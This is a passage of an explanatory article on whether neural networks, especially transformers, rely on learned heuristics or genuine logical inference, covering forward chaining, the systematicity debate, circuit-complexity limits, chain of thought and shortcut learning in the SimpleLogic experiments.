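# Heuristics and formal reasoning in neural networks: can training turn learned heuristics into reliable logical inference?

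## What separates a heuristic from a rule of logic?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, which training adjusts using examples, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. Large language models are neural networks, and they answer many questions in logic and arithmetic correctly. A network may reach a correct answer by applying a rule of inference, a step from premises to conclusion that is justified by their form alone. Or it may apply a heuristic, a learned pattern that gives the right answer for some inputs but is not guaranteed to do so for the rest. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about how much networks rely on each, and about whether training can turn heuristics into reliable inference.

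### One problem, solved twice

Suppose we know two facts, A and B, and two rules: if A and B, then C; and if C, then D. Does D follow?

The textbook procedure for this is forward chaining. It starts with the set of known facts, finds every rule whose conditions are all in the set, adds the conclusions of those rules, and repeats until a pass adds nothing. On the first pass, A and B are in the set, so C is added. On the second pass, C is in the set, so D is added. The third pass adds nothing, and D follows because it is in the final set.

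One heuristic is that a query is probably true if the problem has many rules. A definite version answers "yes" whenever there are at least two rules. It also gives "yes" here, without checking any of the letters. It may even score well on randomly generated puzzles, since each extra rule is one more possible route to the query. But if the fact B is removed, there are still two rules, so the heuristic still answers "yes". The right answer is now "no", because the first rule needs B and the second needs C, and forward chaining stops at once without them.

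The answer is "no" because the argument is no longer valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. With B gone, suppose A is true and B, C and D are false. The remaining fact is true, and both rules hold because neither has its conditions met. All the premises are therefore true while the conclusion, D, is false, so the argument is invalid. By contrast, the step that forward chaining repeats, called modus ponens (if X then Y; X; therefore Y), is valid for any X and Y.

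Both rules in the problem are definite clauses, which are rules of the form "if A and B and so on, then C" with exactly one conclusion. A fact is a definite clause with no conditions. For definite clauses, forward chaining derives exactly the statements that follow from the facts and rules. Each statement it adds follows by modus ponens. If we count every statement in the final set as true and every other statement as false, all the facts and rules hold, because any rule whose conditions are true has already added its conclusion to the set. A statement left out of the set can therefore be false while all the facts and rules hold, so it does not follow from them.

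Reasoning depth is the number of inference steps that must come one after another. If $S_0$ is the set of facts, and $S_{t+1}$ is $S_t$ plus the conclusions of all rules whose conditions are in $S_t$, then the depth of a statement is the smallest $t$ for which $S_t$ contains it. A and B have depth 0, C has depth 1, and D has depth 2. A puzzle with a hundred rules can have depth 1 if a single step reaches the query.

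A network could also memorise answers, but there are soon too many possible problems. With four letters and rules of one or two conditions, there are 24 possible rules. These give $2^{24}$ sets of rules, which combine with 16 sets of facts and four queries to make about a billion problems. A fifth letter raises the count to roughly 180 quadrillion. A memorised table is useless on any problem outside it, whereas a heuristic gives an answer to new problems but gets some of them wrong. An algorithm such as forward chaining gets them all right with a few lines of instructions. Real networks may well mix the three.

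Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, points out that computing depends on heuristics. He calls their use principled where one can state exactly what one wants and has reason to think that no method delivers it in every case. Compilers, for example, rely on heuristics because some properties of programs are not computable. This justification does not apply to definite clauses, where forward chaining is exact and takes little computation. A network that counts rules is therefore using a pattern that happened to work in training rather than making a sensible compromise on a hard problem.

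### Three marks of applying a rule

To apply a rule of logic, rather than merely agree with it on most examples, a system must respond to an argument's form regardless of its content, handle every instance of that form, and be able to chain inferences to any depth.

One difference is that a rule of logic applies regardless of content. "If the moon is made of cheese, mice can vote; the moon is made of cheese; therefore mice can vote" is a valid argument. Someone who rejects it because mice cannot vote has judged the conclusion rather than the inference.

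The classic statement of coverage is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Inferring P from "P and Q" and inferring P from "P and Q and R" are the same operation, detaching one part of a conjunction, so a mind that performs it should manage both. Nothing in the networks of their day ruled out a mind that could simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not with two, four or six. On this view, a gap in performance that logic gives no reason for is stronger evidence of a heuristic than a low score.

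Small error rates accumulate when rules are chained. Valiant proposes a system that chains learned, and therefore uncertain, rules. In his example, the rules are learned to 90% accuracy, and the conclusion from chaining them is guaranteed to perhaps 80%. If errors add up, the guarantee falls to 50% after five such rules and to zero after ten. Modus ponens adds no error, so if the premises are true, every conclusion is true no matter how long the chain is.

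People also lose track of long arguments, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that they do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit is memory and attention rather than knowledge of the rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn also say it would be unsurprising for a mind to handle a short inference but not a much longer one of the same type. Failure on inferences with many steps is therefore weak evidence against a rule, and failure on a short problem whose wording has changed is much stronger evidence.

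### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Each position in the sequence has a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others (in most language models, only earlier ones) and adds a weighted blend of their information. The feed-forward part processes each position separately with a bank of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, which determines how strongly it responds, and adds its own pattern to the vector in proportion to that response.

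Both parts add to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position accumulates the results of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

A network could conceivably solve the puzzle above by forward chaining. Attention in an early layer would carry "A is true" and "B is true" to the position of the first rule, where a neuron would respond only when both are present. A later layer would then carry the resulting C to the second rule. It is just as easy to imagine neurons that respond to the number of times "if" occurs.

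Whether a network ends up with a heuristic or an algorithm depends on training. In gradient descent, a program measures the error between the network's outputs and the right answers on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with another batch. The error depends only on outputs, so a heuristic and an algorithm that agree on every training example have the same training error.

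One way to tell a heuristic from a rule of logic is to choose the test problems carefully. An in-distribution test draws new problems by the same process that produced the training data, so a heuristic that worked in training will usually work again. An out-of-distribution test changes that process, for example by using deeper chains of reasoning, unfamiliar words, or a different number of rules.

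Another way to tell a heuristic from a rule is to look at the network's components. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. To find one, researchers use ablation, in which they switch a component off, or fix it at its average value, and measure what gets worse. They also use activation patching, in which they run the network on two inputs, such as the puzzle with fact B and the puzzle without it, and copy one internal activation from the first run into the second. If the answer flips from "no" to "yes", that activation helps cause the answer.

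A model can do all of this before writing a word, which is called implicit reasoning. With chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate steps ("A and B hold, so C; C holds, so D") and can read them back as it continues. This difference bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that a network can gain memory only by gaining units, which makes it a different machine, whereas a Turing machine just needs more tape. A transformer that writes out its steps has something like tape, because the text grows while the weights stay the same.

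### The dispute over systematicity

In the 1980s, connectionists proposed neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the rival classical view, which modelled thought as operations on structured symbols. Their main argument starts from a property they call systematicity, which means that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain related ones. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could understand one but not the other, since each entry can be learned without the rest. Symbolic systems explain systematicity because the two sentences consist of the same parts in the same kind of structure. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed, a node that stands for "P and Q" has no parts, even though its label does.

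Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that networks explain systematicity, not that networks can behave systematically. They accepted that a symbol-processing machine can be built out of network units, and thought connectionism might well describe how the brain implements one. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four covers the language perfectly but doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences and not three.

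Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) describes two main connectionist replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. One is that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn suppose, and the other is that better architectures make networks more systematic. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, for example, combined a vector for a role ("the one who loves") with a vector for its filler ("John"), which gives a network something close to sentence parts. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed half a dozen such models but commented that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Symbols make systematicity the default but don't guarantee it. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can design a symbolic system to accept aRb and reject bRa, although this takes a more complicated grammar.

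Lake and Baroni kept a standard transformer architecture and changed the training. They trained a network with 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle, and "fep" means that the circle before it appears three times. In each task, the network was given a few worked examples and then had to interpret new combinations. On a language held back for testing, it gave the rule-governed answer in 82.4% of samples, compared with 80.7% for 25 human participants. On a benchmark where a model is shown the verb "jump" once and must then use it in longer commands, the same architecture had an error rate of 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with theirs.

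That is a striking effect for training alone, but the error rate was still 100% on benchmark problems with longer outputs or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni say their method does not help a network generalize beyond the range of tasks it has practised.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then retested the version that Lake and Baroni had trained only on answers that followed the rules. Of 100 random strings in the test language, the network got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under some assignments, and 25 under none. It could learn a word meaning "repeat" for two to eight repetitions, the range in its training, but not for nine or for one, and a memory limit cannot explain the failure at one. When they retrained it without any rule of length four, it could not reliably handle that length.

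Some of the network's errors are less serious than others. On the string studied most closely, the network was right for about 46% of assignments, but in another 24% its output fitted a different way of bracketing the string. Human participants were also not tested on the new strings. Still, accuracy on that string ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which colour the network had to generalise to, even though the choice of colour is irrelevant to the rule. On this evidence, the network is not independent of content and does not have full coverage.

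Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to large models. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that networks still lack human-like systematicity, while *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that the remaining gap is "smaller than ever before". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an answer. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that the original challenge concerned internal representations, while most tests measure behaviour.

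In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the more hopeful reading with an example from grammar. To turn "the dog that can bark is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is", the verb of the main clause. Early networks learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead, which works for simple sentences but produces nonsense here. Later models trained on the same data with a different objective learned the rule that follows sentence structure. Grammar is not deduction, but in at least this case a better rule replaced a heuristic without new data.

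### Rules that language models infer from examples

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) test logical concepts more directly in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They gave language models a task designed for people, which is to work out from examples what makes an object "wudsy". The objects vary in size, colour and shape, and the hidden rule might be "blue or small" or "the only blue object in its set". Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or", and the other 78 also needed quantifiers such as "all" and "some". On the last quarter of the objects, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. For the quantifier rules, GPT-4 labelled 73.7% correctly, compared with 79.2% for people.

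Loo and colleagues note that accurate labelling does not show that the model has found a rule, so they had GPT-4 state its rule each time before labelling the next objects. For the simpler rules, 96.3% of its labels fitted the rule it had stated. Yet its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for a symbolic model with built-in logical operators. When the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 ended with "small (triangle or rectangle)", which accounts for 70% of the labels. For the quantifier rules, it never arrived at an equivalent rule and mostly combined features of earlier positive examples.

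They take the 96.3% as a sign that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation. But the model wrote its rule first and could read it while labelling, so the figure may show only that it can follow a rule already on the page. Accuracy on the simpler rules also fell, from 98.7% to 93.4%, when GPT-4 had to state one, which is a little odd if it was already using the same rule without stating it.

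Their last experiment is the most relevant to what training can do. They tuned a small open model, Gemma 7B, to match the pattern of human answers, leaving out 20 of the 112 rules. It matched people on those 20 about as well as a version tuned on all 112, which is hard to explain by tricks specific to each rule. But the held-out rules shared their logical parts with the others. On rules about which colour is in the majority or the minority, a concept found nowhere in the 112, the tuned model behaved almost exactly like the untuned one. Even tuning directly on the minority rule raised the share of human variation the model explained on the majority rule only from 0 to 22%.

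## Could a transformer carry out logical inference if it had the right weights?

Training can turn a network's heuristics into logical inference only if some setting of its weights carries out inference. Expressive power is what an architecture can compute with ideal weights, while research on learnability is about which weights training finds. Researchers have written down suitable weights for small problems with definite clauses, so we know that such weights exist for those problems.

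### A transformer with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, set the weights of BERT by hand. BERT is a transformer released by Google in 2018 in which each position can attend to the whole text, including later positions. Their problems use 5 to 30 adjectives in place of letters, with up to 120 rules of one to three conditions each and a reasoning depth of up to six.

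The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature, which is a list of numbers that identifies one letter, and a truth value, which is 1 if the network has derived that letter so far and 0 if not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies. The query D becomes the rule "if D, then D".

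Each later layer makes one pass of forward chaining. Its attention part has three heads, which are separate attention computations that run side by side, one for each condition slot. Each head compares its condition with every conclusion in the problem. If the condition has signature $s$, and a conclusion has signature $s'$ and truth value $v$, their matching score is

$$\beta\,(s\cdot s' + v/4),$$

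where $\beta$ is a large constant. The product $s\cdot s'$ is 1 for the same letter and below 0.5 for different letters. A different letter therefore scores less than $0.75\beta$, the same letter scores $\beta$, and the same letter once derived scores $1.25\beta$. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so nearly all the weight falls on a derived copy of the letter if there is one. The head returns at least 0.8 for a letter that the network has derived and at most 0.2 for one that it has not.

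The feed-forward part adds up the three returned values. If their sum is $x$, the new truth value of the conclusion is

$$10\,[\max(0,\,x-2.3)-\max(0,\,x-2.4)].$$

When all three conditions hold, $x$ is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. When any of them fails, $x$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. This computes an exact "and" and rounds every value back to 0 or 1, so small errors in the attention do not build up from layer to layer.

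In the problem from the previous section, with facts A and B and the rules "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D", the second layer derives C, the third derives D, and the fourth passes the result to the position that holds the query. In general, a network with $n$ layers solves every such problem of depth up to $n-2$. Zhang and colleagues programmed the 12-layer version, which solved all problems up to depth 10 and needed only a small proportion of BERT's weights. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why their BERT that learned from examples failed on problems of depth six.

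### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The hand-built network uses a layer for each step of inference. Even a cleverer design is very unlikely to handle arbitrarily many steps with the same 12 layers. The argument comes from circuit complexity, where a "circuit" is a network of logic gates rather than a part of a trained model.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, where $k$ is a fixed number. It acts as "or" if $k$ is 1, as "and" if $k$ is the number of inputs, and as a majority vote if $k$ is the smallest whole number greater than half the number of inputs. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$ and the longest path through the circuit stays within a fixed limit. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working at once can solve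 in constant time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer processes all positions at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the hardest part is averaging $n$ numbers in attention, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of these layers therefore still gives a circuit of constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit results from the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at large scale.

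The proof assumes that every number in the network has at most on the order of $\log n$ bits. That is enough to store a token's position. For example, the original GPT-3 read up to 2,048 tokens, and 11 bits can distinguish that many positions. If the number of bits is constant instead, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers fall into a weaker class, AC⁰, and cannot even compute a majority vote. Early proofs that transformers can simulate any computer relied on infinite precision.

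The result also concerns uniform circuits, meaning that one procedure with very little memory can write out the circuit for any given $n$. Without this condition, each input length could have an unrelated circuit with answers built in, and together these circuits could solve problems that no algorithm can. The uniform version is the relevant one because a transformer uses the same weights at every length.

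Entailment from definite clauses is the problem of deciding whether a query follows from given facts and rules. Forward chaining solves it in a number of steps polynomial in the input length, so it belongs to P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomially many steps. Entailment is also P-complete, which means that a computer can rewrite any problem in P as an entailment problem with little computation. The rules can describe a computer's operation, for instance "if the machine is in state 3 at step 5 and the symbol there is 1, then it is in state 7 at step 6". A constant-depth circuit for entailment would therefore give constant-depth circuits for everything in P, and TC⁰ would equal P. Merrill and Sabharwal state the result for Horn-clause satisfiability, which is nearly the same problem because a query follows exactly when adding its denial to the facts and rules produces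 a contradiction.

Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ and P differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers gets some definite-clause problem wrong when it has to answer in one pass. Valiant's defence of heuristics fails for small puzzles, but it would then hold for large enough ones, because no exact method would fit in a single pass.

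The theorem doesn't specify a size at which errors must begin, and it concerns the worst case. A transformer could be right on every problem anyone would write down, or on all but a few contrived ones, without contradicting the theorem.

### Doubling the path at each step

For some problems, using one layer per inference is wasteful. Suppose every rule has a single condition, and 15 of the rules form a path: if P₀, then P₁; if P₁, then P₂; and so on up to P₁₅. Given P₀, forward chaining takes 15 passes to derive P₁₅, so the hand-built design would need 17 layers.

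The alternative is to join paths instead of extending one path from its start. Let $B_t(i,j)$ be true if the network has found a path from $P_i$ to $P_j$ after $t$ rounds. At the start, it has the single steps, and each letter also counts as reaching itself. Each round applies

$$B_{t+1}(i,j)\ \text{ if, for some } k,\ B_t(i,k)\ \text{and}\ B_t(k,j).$$

| Round | Longest path found | Farthest letter reached from P₀ |
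|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 step | P₁ |
| 1 | 2 steps | P₂ |
| 2 | 4 steps | P₄ |
| 3 | 8 steps | P₈ |
| 4 | 15 steps | P₁₅ |

The last round joins the eight steps from P₀ to P₈ with the seven from P₈ to P₁₅. The network already has the second path because it builds paths from every letter in parallel. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the path length, so a path of a thousand steps needs only ten rounds.

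Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this into a transformer that repeats a block of two layers once per round. It also needs 18 other layers and $n^3$ padding tokens, blank tokens that serve as workspace. For the 16 letters above, that takes 26 layers and 4,096 padding tokens, so the plain forward-chaining design is shallower. For 32 letters in a single path, the doubling design takes 28 layers and forward chaining takes 33. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers suffice for 128 letters and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, which they regard as practically unbounded. However, 2.1 billion letters would need about $10^{28}$ padding tokens, so the obstacle would be padding rather than depth.

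Other designs need fewer layers per round. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), each layer after an initial set-up doubles the distance over which the network can tell whether one point leads to another. Doing much better than doubling seems unlikely. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) links transformers to a standard model of parallel computers, where the number of rounds needed by every known method for finding connections in sparse graphs grows at least logarithmically with the graph's size.

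Doubling does not work for definite clauses in general. Joining "if P, then Q" with "if Q, then R" gives "if P, then R", which is no longer than the original rules. But joining "if A and B, then C" with "if C and E, then F" gives "if A and B and E, then F", which is longer than either. Conditions can accumulate with each join, and the number of possible combined rules grows exponentially with the number of letters. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even if the number of layers grows as a fixed power of $\log n$, transformers cannot decide Horn-clause satisfiability unless the complexity classes P and NC are equal. NC is the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of $\log n$. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) confirms that padded transformers with this many repeated layers can solve exactly the problems in NC. *Revisiting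 Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results for padded transformers are robust to the type of attention and the width, provided that each position has enough memory to store an index.

### What written steps add

A model that writes out its steps runs all its layers again for each token. In the four-letter problem, it could write "C" after one pass, then use "C" as a given on the next pass to write "D". Each pass only has to find one rule whose conditions have all been given or derived but whose conclusion has not, which takes a fixed number of layers. A problem with $n$ letters needs at most $n$ such steps, whatever its reasoning depth.

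*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the much more general result that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and each token records what the machine did at one step. The transformer has no tape, so it works out the current symbol from these records. It adds up the recorded movements to find where the machine is now, finds the last time the machine was at that place, and copies the symbol the machine wrote there.

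How much this helps depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only logarithmically with the input length, the model stays within TC⁰. If it grows linearly, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. Quadratic growth is enough to decide whether a path exists between two nodes in a directed graph. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which include entailment from definite clauses at every size.

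These constructions assume a somewhat idealised model, in which attention falls entirely on the best-matching positions, each position attends only to those strictly before it, and precision grows with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates in $T$ written steps even with constant precision.

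Written steps are slower than extra layers because the model must produce them one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. The 15-step path takes 15 written letters, compared with four rounds of doubling.

### Whether training finds such weights

On some tasks, trained networks come close to what the theory allows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) trained transformers to track the arrangement of five objects through a long series of shuffles, a task that also needs logarithmic depth. They recorded the longest series on which each network was at least 95% accurate. According to the line they fitted to the results, a series of length $n$ takes $4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$ layers. That is 4.8 more layers each time the length doubles, close to the four in their theoretical construction. By that formula, going from 6 to 24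 layers raises the longest series from about 23 shuffles to about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven shuffles. These figures are for the best of several training runs at each size, so they show what training can achieve, and a typical run may do worse.

Results on path-finding are less encouraging. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to choose the next step on a path to a goal, which is the same as proof search with one-condition rules. With carefully designed training data, a 6-layer network solved almost every problem. Inside the network, they found evidence that it joined paths much as in the table above. But training became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters or having the model write out its steps did not remove the difficulty. The doubling construction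 exists for these larger graphs too, so its existence is a poor guide to what ordinary training will achieve.

Researchers have also proved theorems about training itself. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) covers reasoning in written steps, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) covers path-finding, provided the network gets the right data. These theorems cover particular tasks and do not imply that a language model trained on ordinary text will learn to apply definite clauses.

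### Which algorithms should extend to longer inputs

A network trained only on short problems may learn a method that works equally well on longer ones, or one that works only at the lengths it has seen. The theory of length generalisation is an attempt to predict which method it will learn. The theory grew out of RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform.

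In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023) restricted the RASP language to operations that they expected transformers to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. They conjectured that a transformer will tend to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The idea is that training favours simple solutions, so if the simplest solution for short inputs also works for long ones, the network has probably learned it. For example, copying a text is easy if no token occurs twice, because the network can find the current token in the original and copy whatever follows it. If tokens repeat, that lookup is ambiguous, and the network has to keep track of exact positions. Xinting Huang and colleagues (2024) made the idea more precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They used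 C-RASP, a related language based on counting, and proved that an idealised training procedure generalises to longer inputs on tasks that suitable C-RASP programs solve.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) compared lookup by position with lookup by symbol more directly. They trained 12-layer transformers on two tasks that both involve one to four jumps backwards through a sequence. In one task, a number gives the length of the jump. In the other, the second letter of a pair such as "GD" gives the first letter of the pair to jump to. The networks used rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. To jump by a given distance, a head needs a query vector at a precise angle, so longer inputs require finer distinctions between angles. A head that matches letters doesn't need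 this precision. As this analysis predicts, the networks could still do the letter task on substantially longer inputs than the number task, and the same contrast appeared in existing language models.

This is a good sign for forward chaining, which finds rules by matching letters, regardless of the rules' positions. A network that has learned it properly should handle many more rules than it saw in training. But longer problems are not always deeper, and Urrutia and colleagues' sequences involved at most four jumps. Saparov and colleagues varied depth. When they trained a network on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, it also solved problems that required 13 and 14, but no more. The same architecture was nearly perfect up to 20 steps when trained on problems that deep, so it had enough layers for them.

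## Why do models trained on logic problems learn shortcuts?

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to show that it can carry out forward chaining. When they trained BERT on examples of the same problems, it instead learned shortcuts, which are heuristics that rely on statistical links between surface features and answers in the training data.

### Two ways to sample the same problems

Zhang and colleagues called their set of problems SimpleLogic. Each problem uses fixed templates to state rules such as "If tame, then friendly", facts such as "Alice is tender", and a query about one more adjective. The adjectives have no meaning in the task, so a model needs no knowledge of the world.

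Drawing uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic problems would give almost no variety, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers. The rules-first sampler chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills them in at random, and runs forward chaining to find the answers. The labels-first sampler sorts the adjectives into layers, chooses the answers by labeling each adjective true or false, and then adds rules consistent with those labels, never one with true conditions and a false conclusion. Either sampler can produce any SimpleLogic problem.

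They drew 80,000 problems from each sampler for every reasoning depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 per dataset. If the query does not follow, depth measures how many steps back a search must go before every possible proof has failed. They trained one BERT on each dataset and a third on a mixture of both. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems held back for testing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
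|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
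| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The rules of logic are the same for both samplers, so a network that applied them would score about the same on problems from either. But at depth 6, the BERT trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5% on problems from that sampler and 57.3% on problems from the other. Random guessing would score 50%.

The length of the reasoning doesn't explain that drop for the BERT trained on labels-first problems. As the fourth row shows, this model scored 99.0% at depth 6 on its own kind of problem but only 53.0% at depth 2 on the other kind, where its score rose again at greater depths. There is no logical reason for a system to manage six steps in one dataset and fail at two in another. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, this is strong evidence of a heuristic.

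Training on both kinds of problem did not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues changed the labels-first sampler slightly so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, the accuracy of the third BERT, which was trained on both kinds, fell from 95.6% to 55.2% at depth 6. They found no sign that adding more kinds of data would produce reasoning. But they tried only two samplers and one variant, so a much broader mixture might have done better.

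### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Entailment is monotonic, which means that adding facts or rules to a problem can produce new conclusions but never undo existing ones. A randomly chosen query is therefore more likely to have the answer "yes" when the problem has many rules.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a problem uses the letters A, B and C, where A is the only fact and C is the query. If each rule has one condition, there are six possible rules, such as "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". C follows if the problem contains "if A, then C", or both "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". We can count the sets of rules of each size for which C follows.

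| Number of rules | Possible sets | Sets where C follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If a sampler picks each number of rules equally often, the heuristic "answer yes if there are at least three rules" is right 82.5% of the time, even though it ignores what the rules say. It wrongly answers "yes" to "if B, then A; if C, then A; if C, then B", where nothing else follows from A. It also wrongly answers "no" to "if A, then B; if B, then C", where C follows from A.

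In the rules-first data, the share of "yes" answers rises with the number of rules, from 49.9% in problems with 38 rules to 92.7% in problems with 80. Zhang and colleagues found that the share also rises in labels-first and uniformly sampled problems, but along different curves. A network that has learned how rule counts relate to answers in one dataset will therefore misjudge problems from another.

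### Removing one feature leaves others

The obvious remedy is to discard problems until half the answers are "yes" at every rule count. If a share $p$ of the problems in a group has the more common answer, only a share $2(1-p)$ of the group survives. To end up with as many problems as before, the sampler must generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. For problems with 80 rules, $p$ is 0.927 and $k$ is nearly 7. Zhang and colleagues balanced the data up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the problems, by generating 5.6 million problems and keeping a tenth of them. Going up to 110 rules would have meant generating roughly 56 million.

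The BERT trained on ordinary rules-first problems was 95.5% accurate on them at depth 6, but 88.3% accurate on the balanced ones. The balanced problems come from the same sampler, so the network must have been using the number of rules or something closely related to it. Training on balanced problems instead raised accuracy on labels-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. But the BERT trained this way scored 97.0% on ordinary rules-first problems, so most of the gap between samplers remained.

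The three-letter example shows why. Suppose a sampler draws only problems with three rules, and draws "yes" and "no" problems equally often. The number of rules no longer helps predict the answer, but the number of rules with C as their conclusion still does. All 13 "yes" problems have at least one such rule, while four of the seven "no" problems have none. Answering "yes" whenever such a rule exists, without checking whether its condition holds, is therefore right for every "yes" problem and 57% of the "no" problems, or 79% overall.

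SimpleLogic has many features of this kind. More facts make a "yes" more likely, and more conditions per rule make it less likely. Combinations of features predict the answer better than single features do. In rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are "yes". The share rises to 97.5% if the average number of adjectives per rule is also between 2.65 and 2.75 (counting each fact as a rule with one adjective), and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. To balance these groups, the sampler would have to generate about 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many problems, respectively. A balanced dataset would need every other combination of values to be balanced too. Some features may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

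Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features jointly is infeasible. Their calculation covers only sampling problems at random and discarding some, so it does not rule out designing problems from the start so that known heuristics fail. No method could remove every predictive feature, because the result of forward chaining is a feature that predicts the answer perfectly. The practical aim is to make easily computed features uninformative enough that the network does better by learning the algorithm.

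### Shortcuts in language and arithmetic

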